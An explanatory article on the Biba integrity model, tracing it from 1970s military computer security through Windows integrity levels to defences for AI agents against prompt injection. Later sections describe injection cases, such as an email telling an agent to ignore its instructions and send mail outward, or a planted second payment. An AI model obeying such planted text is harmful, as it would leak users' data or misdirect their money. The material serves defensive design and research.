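# The Biba integrity model: "no read down, no write up", from 1970s computer security to AI agents

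## Biba's 1977 report: the problem, the rules and the proof

The Biba model is a set of rules for computer systems that keep unreliable data from corrupting the data and programs on which other work depends. Kenneth Biba, a researcher at the MITRE Corporation in Massachusetts, first wrote the rules in 1975 and revised them in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Every program and file has an integrity level, which labels how far people trust it not to be corrupt. In the best-known version, a program may not read anything below its own level ("no read down") or write to anything above it ("no write up"). This reverses the rules of the Bell–LaPadula model, an older model for protecting secrets. Since 2022, people who design AI agents (language models with tools for sending mail, moving money or changing files) have returned to Biba's rules because such an agent often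 reads text that an attacker may have written.

### Subjects, objects and the reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel worried more about a legitimate user writing a hostile program and running it on the shared machine than about outsiders breaking in.

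Anderson's report divides a system into subjects, such as running programs, and the objects they act upon, such as files and databases. A mechanism called a reference monitor checks every attempt by a subject to use an object against a list of what that subject may do. The monitor has to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough for people to test completely. Anderson measured GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. GCOS III had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and most of it ran with the memory checks switched off.

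A reference monitor needs a policy to enforce, and the military's first concern was secrecy. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began the mathematical work, and the model that bears their names has two central rules. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, writes them with λ(x) for the secrecy label of x:

- Subject s may read object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- Subject s may write object o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

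The reading rule, as one would expect, bars people without a Secret clearance from reading Secret files. The writing rule is less intuitive, but it protects against hostile programs. Sandhu imagines a trustworthy user, Dick, who edits a confidential file with a text editor that Harry gave him. The editor works well, but it also copies the file, without Dick's knowledge, to a place where Harry can read it. Dick has done nothing wrong, so vetting him more carefully would not have helped. The writing rule stops the copy because a program running at the Secret level cannot write to anything less secret.

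An Unclassified program may write to a Secret file, and so may damage or destroy it. Sandhu calls this side effect curious. Some versions of the model avoid it by letting subjects write only at their own level.

### One label cannot do two jobs

Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes. Many routine programs use it, and in a national emergency the military's logistics programs also depend on it. A falsified route could then do more harm than a leaked one, so nearly everyone should be able to read the database but very few should be able to change it.

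Suppose a secrecy label is the only protection for a database that routine programs need to read. If the database is Unclassified, every program can read it, but under the Bell–LaPadula writing rule only Unclassified programs can change it, and those are the ones the military has vetted least. If it is Top Secret, the routine programs can't read it but can still overwrite it, because the rule allows writing to a higher level. A stricter version of the rule, which allows writing only at a program's own level, would prevent the overwriting, but the routine programs still couldn't read the database. Biba saw the same conflict in shared code. Every program should be able to use a library routine that computes the best route, but a logistics program that calls it needs assurance that nobody has tampered with it.

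His answer was a second label, independent of the first. The database can be Unclassified for secrecy and Top Secret for integrity.

The second label is meant to protect integrity. For Biba, a part of a system has integrity if people can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, even if that code is not a good one. He assumes that someone checked the part at the start and found that it works as its maker intended. He counts any later modification that the check did not allow for as sabotage.

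Biba compares direct sabotage to stabbing someone and indirect sabotage to poisoning their food. In a computer, direct sabotage is one program overwriting another program's code or data. Indirect sabotage is one program getting another to take in a corrupt file or a hostile subroutine, after which the victim does the damage itself. Direct sabotage is easier to stop because the system only has to check who is writing to what. To stop indirect sabotage, the system has to determine, at each access, where the information originally came from and who has handled it since.

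Biba also considered harm a program does to itself, for instance by overwriting its own instructions through a badly set pointer. He left that to program verification, which checks code mathematically before it runs.

Biba counts executing code as a form of reading, because a program must fetch instructions before it can execute them. Any limit on what a program may read therefore also limits what code it may run. He counts invoking, in which one subject asks another to do something, as a form of writing, because the request changes the state of the subject that receives it.

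### The strict integrity policy

Here il(x) means the integrity level of x. Biba suggested integrity classes that mirror the secrecy ones, with Top Secret for information whose unauthorised modification could do "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret and Confidential below it. A level consists of a class and a set of compartments for areas of work such as logistics or budget control. One level is below another only if its class is no higher and the other level has all of its compartments. Two levels can therefore be incomparable, with neither above the other.

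The strict integrity policy has three rules:

- Subject s may read object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- Subject s may write object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
- Subject s₁ may invoke subject s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

The writing rule and the invoking rule block direct sabotage. The reading rule blocks the indirect kind.

When these rules are combined with the Bell–LaPadula rules, the route database behaves as Biba wanted. Any program can read it, because no program is below Unclassified in secrecy or above Top Secret in integrity. Only a program with Unclassified secrecy and Top Secret integrity can change it.

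Biba then proved that information cannot climb, however roundabout the route. Take any chain of objects o₁, o₂, …, oₙ₊₁ in which each subject sᵢ reads oᵢ and then writes oᵢ₊₁. The writing rule gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ), and the reading rule gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Putting them together,

il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).

So each object in the chain is no higher than the one before it, and the last is no higher than the first. The proof makes no assumption about what the programs do with the information in between.

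Suppose a file of unchecked road reports from the public is at Low, a planner's working file is at Middle, and the route database is at High. For a false report to reach the database through the working file, some program has to read the reports and write to the working file. A program must be at Low to read the reports and at Middle or above to write to the working file, so no program can do both. Adding more files to the chain does not help an attacker, because some program would still have to read from one level and write to a higher one, which the rules forbid. Data can still move down the levels. A Middle program can copy routes from the database into the working file, and a Low program can turn the working file into a public map.

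The drawback of these rules is that the more trusted a subject is, the less it may read. A small exercise from Young's University of Texas lecture, *Modeling Integrity*, shows this. One subject has the high level and all three compartments, and the three objects are all at the low level. This subject may write to every object but read none of them. A subject at the low level with no compartments may read all three but write to only one.

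Renaming a folder so that a familiar path leads to a different file is also sabotage, so Biba required every folder to have at least as much integrity as anything inside it. Integrity then stays the same or falls as you move down from the root of the file system, while secrecy stays the same or rises. A given program cannot reach some branches because they are too secret, too untrustworthy, or both.

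### Three ways to let the program read

Biba worked out several alternatives to strict integrity, which differ mainly in what happens when a High program tries to read Low data. For example, a High program might try to read the Low road reports before updating the High route database.

| Policy | May it read the Low reports? | May it then write to the High database? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict integrity | No | Yes, with nothing from the reports |
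| Low-water mark | Yes, and the program drops to Low | No |
| Low-water mark with falling objects | Yes, and the program drops to Low | Yes, and the database drops to Low |
| Ring | Yes, and no level changes | Yes, and no level changes |

Under the low-water mark policy a subject may read anything, but its level after reading is

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)),

the lower of the two. (If the levels are incomparable, it becomes the highest level that is below both.) The rules for writing and invoking stay as they were. Biba proved the same theorem for this policy, and the reason is much the same: once a program has read something, it is no higher than what it read, and it can write no higher than itself. The proof does need accesses to happen one at a time, with the read complete before the write begins.

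So the protection is as good as under strict integrity, but Biba objected that what a program may do now depends on what it has already done. If the program in the example had updated the database before reading the reports, both steps would have been allowed. Because it read the reports first, it can no longer update the database. Biba describes this as a program inadvertently sabotaging its own processing, with no remedy except restarting it. Under strict integrity, a program that is refused a read goes without that one file and can carry on at its old level.

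In another version, the objects' levels fall too. When s writes to o, the object's level becomes min(il(s), il(o)), so the write always succeeds and any loss of integrity shows in the object's new level. Biba thought this ill-suited to a computer system because it reveals corruption without preventing it, and a few careless programs could reduce everything to the lowest level in use. He did keep a variant as an auditing tool, in which the system blocks nothing and tracks a separate "corruption level" for each subject and object. He thought that might help a community whose members mostly trust one another, though it reveals a problem only after it has happened.

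The ring policy takes its name from a hardware protection mechanism in Multics, the time-sharing system for which Biba was writing. Levels stay fixed and writing up is still forbidden, but a program may read data at any level. The theorem no longer holds, because the High program can read a false report, accept it, and write it into the database without breaking any rule. Only the program's own checks on its inputs can prevent this. Biba compared dropping the reading rule to dropping the writing rule from Bell–LaPadula. In both cases, the remaining rule blocks a direct attack but not a Trojan horse.

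Biba recommended strict integrity because it gives the strongest protection he considered practicable, without the changing levels of the low-water mark policy. It is also simple, and simple rules are easier to enforce in a way that an outside authority can certify. In the MITRE report, he acknowledged that some users would find the policy too cumbersome. They could fall back on the ring policy or, if that was still too much, on the version of Bell–LaPadula that allows writing only at one's own level, or on auditing alone. Biba expected strict integrity to be most useful where many programs at several different levels share data. Millen (2011) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Biba Model* that strict integrity is the policy people now know by Biba's name.

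### Is integrity really secrecy upside down?

Biba called strict integrity the "complement" or "dual" of the secrecy policy, and swapping ≤ and ≥ in the formulas does turn one into the other. Sandhu goes further and argues that the two models are not fundamentally different. Both let information move in only one direction through an ordered set of labels, and the choice of which end to call the top is arbitrary. A machine that can enforce one model can therefore enforce the other if someone reverses the labels.

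I think this has to be right as a claim about how information moves, and it was useful to Biba, who could reuse verification methods from the secrecy work. But it leaves out something about what the two models protect. *Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on Biba's report, states the difficulty most briefly: a subject must read a secret to leak it, but it can introduce bad data without reading any.

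Even if every program on a Bell–LaPadula system is hostile, secrets cannot flow down through files, though the programs might signal to each other through side effects the model does not cover, such as how much memory they use. Under strict integrity, however, a hostile program at High can ruin the route database by filling it with nonsense, without reading anything. Biba's theorem still holds in that case because no information has risen from a lower level.

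In *Information Integrity Policies*, Li, Mao and Zdancewic describe a function that takes two trusted numbers and returns their sum, labelled as trusted. A hostile programmer changes a + b to a − a. The function still uses only trusted inputs, so a checker that tracks information flow accepts it, even though it now always returns zero. This kind of vandalism is harmless to secrecy, and they compare it to shredding a secret document, which only makes the secret safer.

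In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider distinguish two kinds of damage to integrity, contamination and suppression. Biba's rules are about contamination, which is untrusted information reaching a trusted output. It is the exact mirror image of a leak. Suppression is the loss of information that a correct output should have contained. For example, a program that should repeat a trusted message but mixes it with random noise suppresses information without contamination, because it has no untrusted input. Clarkson and Schneider found no meaningful counterpart to suppression for secrecy and concluded that the classical duality between integrity and secrecy was "incomplete".

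Each of Biba's policies therefore involves some trust in the programs themselves, and the Purdue University lecture describes how much. The ring policy requires the most trust, because a program must be able to read anything and still produce output worthy of its level. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may pass on corruption from what it reads but must not add any of its own. Under strict integrity, bad input may also corrupt a program, but the program is trusted to produce output of its own level when its input is at least that good.

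### What Biba left to others

Biba acknowledged most of this. His theorem shows that the rules preserve whatever the labels meant at the start, but the labels come from outside the system. If an official labels a corrupt file High, the rules will protect it and let High programs rely on it.

The Purdue University lecture shows that an object's level could describe either how good its contents are or how important the object is. Biba assigns levels by importance, according to the damage that sabotage would do. But a program that reads a High file under the strict policy relies on the file's quality. Importance and quality match only if somebody has made sure that important files are also good. In the version where objects' levels fall, the label can only describe quality, because corrupting a database does not make it less important.

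Biba also assumed that programs were correct initially. He left checking this to program verification, and he said that nobody had yet shown how to verify the underlying hardware.

Biba's rules are meant to stop malicious modification, and he wrote in a footnote that they have little effect on honest mistakes. He used the example of a monkey that, given long enough at a typewriter, produces *Hamlet*. Similarly, a program with enough privilege will eventually write something wrong by accident, at a level where it is allowed to write. Catching such mistakes takes application-specific checks on what the program writes as well as where.

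## Attempts to use the model in real systems, and Ross Anderson's assessment

Strict integrity keeps road reports out of the route database whether they are false or accurate. Most organisations have to act on information from outside, such as a customer's order or a supplier's invoice. Anyone who tried to use Biba's rules after 1977 had to find a way to let Low data in, and much of the criticism of the model is about how poorly it handles this.

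### Approved procedures instead of levels

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) that businesses had long protected their records without using levels. A company worries mainly about fraud and error, often by authorised staff, and guards against them with bookkeeping methods. Staff may change the accounts only through set procedures, such as double entry, and no one person may carry out every step of a transaction. For a purchase, different people place the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. An employee who could do all four could pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrived.

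Clark and Wilson turned this practice into rules for a computer. They called the data that matters, such as a ledger, "constrained data items". Only programs called "transformation procedures" may change these items, and someone has to certify that each procedure always takes the data from one valid state to another. The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

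Strict integrity lets a High program write anything to a High ledger, while Clark and Wilson's rules let it make only the changes that a certified procedure makes. Their model also has a controlled way to bring in unchecked input, which Biba's lacks. Whatever a clerk types starts out as unconstrained data. A procedure that accepts it must either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it, and the certifier must be satisfied that this holds for every possible input. Deliberately raising the integrity level of data after checking it is called endorsement.

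Certification is the most laborious part, because people have to check each procedure individually, and a complicated program is hard to check for every possible input.

### A program whose level falls while it is working

Timothy Fraser built Biba's low-water mark policy into LOMAC, a Linux extension with two levels. Under this policy, a program may read anything but drops to the level of the lowest thing it has read. System files were High and the network was Low, so a program dropped to Low as soon as it received network traffic.

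Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (not the James P. Anderson of the 1972 study), described the benefit in the first edition of his textbook, *Security Engineering* (2001). Suppose an attacker's traffic takes over a network program and starts a command shell with full administrator privileges. The shell is still Low, so it can't write to the password file, though an ordinary administrator's shell could. Other schemes cut a program's privileges only when it invokes untrusted code. Anderson thought it more prudent to cut them when the program reads untrusted data, because the data itself can carry an attack. In a buffer overflow, for example, oversized input spills into parts of memory that control what the program does next.

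Fraser wanted ordinary users to barely notice LOMAC, and his *LOMAC* (2001) describes an accidental test of this. One evening he reinstalled it on his chief scientist's workstation and forgot to mention it. The chief scientist, an expert user, did not find out until Fraser brought it up 11 days later. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one lightly used machine. LOMAC was unobtrusive partly because it left users' own files at Low, where a hijacked program could destroy them. Early versions allowed a middle level that protected some of these files, but people had to run separate text editors for files at different levels. Fraser left the middle level out of the later prototype.

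High programs had more trouble. LOMAC treated everything in the shared temporary folder as Low, so a High program that wrote a temporary file and read it back would have dropped to Low. As a result, neither the text editor emacs nor the compiler gcc could run at High. Pipes, which Unix programs use constantly to pass data to one another, could also lower a program's level. Fraser's mailing-list post *LWM* (2000) confirms that a program lost integrity when it read Low data through a pipe, and he thought pipes were too common to leave unchecked. Both problems are everyday examples of what Biba called a program sabotaging its own processing.

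A program may also keep access it gained before its level fell. LOMAC checked each read and write when a program asked the operating system for it, but a program can map a file into its memory and then change the file without asking again. A program that mapped a High file and then read from the network could therefore keep changing the file after being demoted. Fraser suggested revoking dangerous mappings when a program is demoted.

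Microsoft's engineers considered the same problem for Windows Vista and decided to keep levels fixed. Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* describes a High program that has many High files open when it reads a Low one and is demoted to Low. If the system closes the High files, the program may stop working properly. If it leaves them open, other Low programs can tamper with the demoted program and reach the High files through it.

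FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, later adopted LOMAC's policy as an optional module. Its manual page, which also appears as DragonFly BSD's *mac lomac.4*, describes an extra label that allows a program to start at a lower level and move back up later. This lets some programs avoid permanent demotion, but the administrator who grants the label has to trust the program not to bring corrupted data up with it.

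### Windows since Vista

Windows Vista brought integrity levels to the mass market in 2007. It has four main levels: Low, Medium, High and System. Ordinary programs run at Medium, programs with administrator rights at High, and background services at System. A file without a label counts as Medium. By default, a program can't write to anything above its own level, even if ordinary permissions would allow it.

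The web browser, Internet Explorer, benefited most. It ran at the Low integrity level and, according to Microsoft's *Mandatory integrity control in Windows Vista* (2006), by the security specialist Steve Riley, could write only to a few places, such as its cookies and history. An attacker who took over the browser could no longer put a keylogger in the startup folder.

Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* states that Windows labels no files above Medium by default and protects system files through ordinary permissions. Anderson's *Multilevel security* (2020), a chapter in the third edition of his book, incorrectly puts critical files at the System level. Labelling each file with its creator's level would have caused trouble for administrators who turned Vista's permission prompts off and later back on. With the prompts off, all their programs ran at High and would have created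 High documents. Once the prompts were back on, their programs would have run at Medium and been unable to open those documents.

Anderson also reports that Microsoft dropped the ban on reading down, and Microsoft's documents support this point. Riley's reason was that under such a ban, a user at Medium could never open anything the browser had saved. Windows still has no such ban. Microsoft's current reference page, *Mandatory Integrity Control*, lists three restrictions that an object's label can impose on programs below it: no writing, no reading and no executing. Only the ban on writing is on by default, and none of the three stops a program from reading something below its own level. Windows still uses the levels themselves, and Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) analyzes a newer Windows feature that relies on them.

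Windows enforces what Biba called the ring policy, in which levels are fixed and a program can read data at any level but cannot write to a higher one. Biba pointed out that under this policy, the data a trusted program reads can still corrupt it. Microsoft acknowledges that attackers have often taken over programs by feeding them malformed files. The Windows design assumes that programs handling untrusted data run at a low level or check the data before using it, but Windows does not require them to do either.

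The one partial exception is that a program launched from a Low file runs at Low, whoever launched it. Biba counts executing as a form of reading, so this amounts to applying the low-water mark policy once, at launch. But a Medium word processor stays at Medium when it opens a Low document.

Windows also lets Low programs read upwards. In Riley's example, a hostile email attachment running at Low can read the user's documents but can't alter them. Anderson concluded that malware at Low can steal all of a user's data, and suggested that some users might want to turn on the ban on reading up for sensitive folders. He thought Microsoft had left the ban off because malware is harder to hide when every program can inspect the rest of the system. Windows does protect the memory of running programs by default, so a Low program can't read a password directly from a Medium program's memory.

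The browser still had to save downloads where people wanted them, which meant writing up. Microsoft's *Protected Mode in Vista IE7* describes two helper programs, called brokers, that did this. One ran at Medium, and the other ran at High and asked for the user's consent before acting. According to Microsoft's *Introduction to the Protected Mode API*, the user picks a folder in a "Save As" box, and the Medium broker copies the download there from the browser's temporary area. Under Windows's labelling rules, a new file made by a Medium program counts as Medium unless the folder has a label of its own. So choosing a folder was normally enough to raise a file's level, and the integrity mechanism did not examine the file's contents.

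Anderson doubted that consent would work much better. He warned in the second edition of *Multilevel Security* (2007) that if all software demanded such approvals, users would learn to approve viruses as well. He added that people had deliberately, if carelessly, installed much of the spyware on home computers, a problem that rules about levels can't solve because the users wanted the programs.

### Where the rules fit

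Anderson was more positive about the model's use outside desktop computing. His main example, in all three editions, is an electrocardiograph (ECG), the machine that records a heart's electrical activity. Its calibration data has to stay correct, so a nurse's session may read the data but not alter it. Resetting the machine clears the patient's readings but not the calibration, and only an authorised technician can recalibrate it. In Biba's terms, the calibration is High and everyday use is Low.

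Railways and power companies have similar arrangements. A station's passenger information system takes data from the signalling system but must not affect it. In an electricity company, as the third edition describes it, the safety systems are at the top. The power dispatching system can read their state but can't interfere with them. The billing system reads the meters without influencing them, and the executives' reporting systems, at the bottom, can read data from all the other systems but can't change them.

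In these cases the High side needs almost nothing from the Low side. Railway signals, for example, don't depend on what the platform display shows, so a ban on reading down doesn't interfere with them. Anderson remarked in the first edition that few of the people who build such systems had heard of Biba. Their designs therefore suggest that one-way flow suits this kind of work, but they provide little evidence of how useful the model is as a guide.

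In 2001 Anderson guessed that the future of multilevel systems might lie more in integrity than in confidentiality. In the second edition of his book, he judged that the next seven years had confirmed this, and gave Vista as the main example. By 2020 the large American military research programme on multilevel secrecy had ended, and most government systems ran at a single level. Mandatory access control had meanwhile spread to Windows, Android and iOS, where it protects the operating system from malware. Anderson was right about integrity, but Biba's integrity levels were less successful. Windows kept only half of Biba's rules, and Android uses a different scheme called type enforcement.

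### Trusted subjects and assured pipelines

Anderson's main objection is that real systems can't work under Biba's rules without numerous exceptions. Car makers usually put the engine on a more critical internal network than the cabin, so that a malicious app on the radio can't operate the brakes. Researchers found in 2010 that this separation was completely inadequate. The airbag is on a less critical network than the engine, but it has to switch the engine off when it inflates, because there may be a fuel fire. This is a write up, and blocking it would make the car more dangerous.

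The usual remedy is a trusted subject, a program allowed to break the rules because the system could not do its work otherwise. LOMAC needed such programs for tasks like keeping logs, and the Windows brokers serve a similar purpose. Biba's theorem covers only chains in which every program obeys the rules, so it does not limit what comes out of a chain that includes a trusted subject. Anderson complains that Biba's model, like Bell–LaPadula, offers no way to protect or confine these programs. They also tend to grow in number. On systems built for secrecy, an uncomfortably large part of the operating system ended up trusted, which made the trusted part harder to check.

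Even with few exceptions, a High program may have contained malicious code from the start. Anderson describes a programmer who hides code in a phone company's billing system. The code stops the system from billing any customer who calls three particular numbers in succession. The billing system needs call records to work, so no rule about levels can block this sequence of calls from reaching it. Anderson thought code review was the only real defence, with some help from bookkeeping checks.

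He also objected that Biba cannot express an assured pipeline, in which data must pass through certain programs in a fixed order. Suppose a collector puts incoming road reports in an inbox, a checker reads the inbox and writes good reports to an approved file, and an updater copies those into the route database. The collector must not be able to skip the checker. Under strict integrity, the collector can write to the inbox only if il(inbox) ≤ il(collector). The checker can read the inbox only if il(checker) ≤ il(inbox), and can write to the approved file only if il(approved) ≤ il(checker). Together these give

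il(approved) ≤ il(checker) ≤ il(inbox) ≤ il(collector).

So the collector is allowed to write directly to the approved file. Any choice of levels that lets the pipeline run also lets the collector bypass the checker.

Earl Boebert and Dick Kain devised type enforcement as an alternative to Biba that avoids this. It puts subjects into groups called domains and objects into groups called types, and a table lists what each domain may do to each type. No domain or type ranks above another, so permission for two steps never implies permission for a short cut. The pipeline needs only five permissions:

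| Domain | Inbox | Approved file | Route database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | Write | None | None |
| Checker | Read | Write | None |
| Updater | None | Read | Write |

A system called LOCK made early use of type enforcement to build pipelines like this one. SELinux, which the US National Security Agency developed, later brought type enforcement to Linux and then to Android. The table guarantees that reports go through the checker, but someone still has to establish that the checker works properly, as Clark and Wilson required for their procedures.

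Type enforcement is harder to set up than a handful of levels because whoever writes the table has to consider every interaction between domains and types, and the number of interactions grows quickly. Administrators often run the software for some months, record what it does, and then block everything else. Anderson warned them to expect another year or so of bug reports after that, and noted in 2020 that the resulting policy may still not be the right one.

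Anderson's broader warning draws on a line from the Greek poet Archilochus, that a fox knows many little things and a hedgehog one big thing. Multilevel security is a hedgehog's approach, and Anderson thought most security engineering needs a fox. In the third edition he wrote that treating every security problem as a hedgehog's problem often leads people to the wrong goals and mechanisms. He had seen designers choose a component with the right official rating and copy out its description instead of working out what their own system needed. But he also wrote, in 2007, that Bell–LaPadula and Biba are the simplest security models anyone knows of, and that "everything else is even harder".

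## Applying the rules to AI agents that read untrusted text

Biba counted executing code as a form of reading, but reading text does not normally mean executing it. An ordinary program that reads a road report doesn't do what the report says, but a language model might. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it looks up as a single stream of text, and it can treat any part of that stream as an instruction.

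In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where a model will read it, written so that the model obeys it. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack in 2022. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. An agent that can send mail may leak the message, whereas a chatbot without tools could only give a bad answer.

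Databases once had a similar problem, because text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers solved it by setting the command's structure before inserting the text. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that the same solution doesn't work for AI agents because natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data. If the model can't enforce that separation itself, software outside it has to, and that software can apply Biba's rules.

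### Three policies and an electricity bill

In Biba's terms, the agent is a subject, and the emails, web pages and files it reads are objects. The user's request has high integrity, and text from strangers has low integrity. Calling a tool that moves money counts as writing to something with high integrity, since Biba treated invoking as a form of writing. Narisetty and colleagues state the resulting rule, which is the low-water mark policy: reading untrusted data lowers the agent's integrity level, and an agent at the lower level may not authorise a high-integrity action.

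Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay an electricity bill that arrived by email. An attacker has planted an instruction in the inbox telling the assistant to send money to another account as well.

Under strict integrity, an assistant at High may not read the inbox. It therefore never sees the planted instruction or the bill, so the user has to type in the payee and the amount.

Under the low-water mark policy, the assistant may read the inbox, but doing so lowers it to Low, and the payment tool then rejects its requests. Neither payment goes out, though the assistant can still tell the user what is in the bill. If the user next asks it to pay the rent, it can't, although it could have before opening the inbox. As with Biba's programs, the remedy is a restart, which for an assistant means a new conversation.

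Under the ring policy, the assistant stays at High after reading the inbox, so it can pay the bill but also the attacker. Designers who restrict an agent's tools but let it read anything follow this policy, as Windows does for ordinary programs. The restrictions help to some extent. For example, a list of approved payees would block a payment to the attacker's own account. But it would not stop an injection that pays an approved company twice, as *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) points out in an analysis of a similar case.

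Apart from such restrictions, the ring policy relies on the model itself to resist untrusted text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that models still do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Developers have trained models to give trusted instructions more weight and have marked untrusted passages with special symbols, but these measures only partly reduce the risk.

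None of the three policies gets the bill paid safely, because the same assistant both reads the email and makes the payment.

### Splitting the agent in two

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner plans the task and calls the tools without ever reading untrusted text, which is handled by a reader that has no tools. The reader's results go into named variables, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

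To pay the electricity bill, the planner might fetch the latest one, have the reader extract the payee and the amount, and then make one payment with those two values. The planner sets the number of payments at one before either model reads the email, so an instruction planted in it can't add a second payment. In effect, the planner stays at High under strict integrity while the reader works at Low.

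However, the split protects only the choice of actions, not the values that go into them. The planted text can still make the reader return the attacker's account number as the payee. The planner then passes the number on without seeing it, and the money goes to the attacker.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) presents a more flexible version, in which the planner may see some results as it works. Each piece of information has a label, which a security monitor uses to decide what reaches the planner. In one test, a user asks the system to read emails about budgets and notify the manager if any budget exceeds $1,000. Two emails from colleagues give budgets of $724 and $1,024, and a third, from an attacker, asks for all the budgets. The monitor withholds the attacker's email but shows the planner the other two, so the planner can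 see that one budget is over the limit.

Wu and colleagues proved that untrusted text cannot affect the plan. Let q be the user's request and π a sequence of steps, and let Q₁ and Q₂ be two collections of information that agree on everything trusted but may differ in everything else. Then

Pr[π | q, Q₁] = Pr[π | q, Q₂].

An attacker who rewrites every untrusted document therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. The proof doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections, much as Biba's theorem doesn't depend on what programs do with the information they read. But the guarantee covers only the plan, so an attacker can still corrupt a summary, for instance by telling the model that writes it to leave everything out.

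No attack in InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 test cases, succeeded against the system with any of the four models that Wu and colleagues tried. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4 Turbo, 28.7% of the basic attacks and 44.5% of the strengthened attacks succeeded. The system did about as well as the ordinary agent on most tests of everyday usefulness. However, Wu and colleagues labelled all tool results as untrusted in the InjecAgent tests and as trusted in the usefulness tests, so the usefulness scores don't show how much work the system can do when the monitor is withholding information.

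### Tracking where each value came from

To protect the values as well as the plan, a system has to remember where each one came from. The theory for this dates from the same period as Biba's report. In 1976 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, in which labels have an order that shows where information may go. When a program combines two values, the result takes the lowest label that is at or above both. If T means trusted and U untrusted, and information may flow from T to U but not back, then

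T ⊔ U = U,

where ⊔ is the operation that combines labels. Biba's low-water mark rule gives the same answer, min(High, Low) = Low. The formulas look different only because Biba puts trusted data at the top of the order and this one puts it at the bottom.

This approach, now called information-flow control, can label individual values inside a program, so the program can hold an untrusted account number without becoming untrusted itself.

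Several agent designers reached Biba's rule by this route. Wu and colleagues cite Denning but not Biba, as do Garby, Gordon and Sands in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026). Narisetty and colleagues name Biba and use his model to compare other people's designs. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a paper on agents' memory, cites both Denning and Biba.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds this kind of tracking to the dual-LLM pattern. As Willison describes it, CaMeL turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language and checks the inputs and outputs of each step. The interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where every value came from. In the electricity bill example, it would have a record that the account number came from an email, and could block the payment or ask the user to confirm it.

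According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It plants injections in the data that agents read during these tasks.

The policy checks reduce task completion much more in banking than the overall figure suggests. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models and no attacks. It completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other when the checks were off, but 18 with each when they were on. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a different mechanism, in which a type checker rejects unsafe code before it runs. Garby and colleagues report a similar drop for that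 system on the Slack tasks, from 15 of 21 to 8 once its policies were on. These results suggest that the rules themselves cause much of the drop, since many of the tasks require an agent to act on untrusted text.

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. CaMeL's planner wrote a program that would carry out whatever instructions the file contained. With the checks switched off, the attacker's text then controlled the tools even though the planner could not see it.

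The CaMeL paper also describes side channels in the system, through which an attacker could infer private data from the agent's behavior. Garby and colleagues found further gaps in the tracking. For example, CaMeL updates a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, but if a secret determines whether the change happens, an unchanged variable also reveals information about the secret. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make CaMeL treat the value as trusted. This second flaw is more serious for integrity because it raises the level of Low data without anyone deciding to endorse it.

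### FIDES: hide the text or lower the level

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, began with an ordinary agent whose whole conversation has one label. Every message the model reads can affect what it does next, so a single untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. The system checks the label before each tool call and refuses consequential actions once the label drops, which is essentially the low-water mark policy.

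Their own system, FIDES, is designed to keep the label from dropping. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool or to a separate model that has no tools. It can also open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore follows the strict integrity policy until the planner opens a variable, and the low-water mark policy after that.

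The checks can also apply different rules to different parts of a tool call. For a message, a policy might require the recipient to come from a trusted source but allow the text to depend on a web page. A similar policy for the electricity bill could allow the amount to come from the email but require the payee to come from the user's own records.

FIDES also allows a limited form of endorsement. If the planner needs to know whether any email asks for a meeting, it can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no. A policy may accept that answer as safe enough to act on. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit a new instruction into it. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their AgentDojo tests.

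Those tests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o, show how many fewer tasks an agent completes under the low-water mark policy and how much of that loss FIDES recovers. The figures are percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
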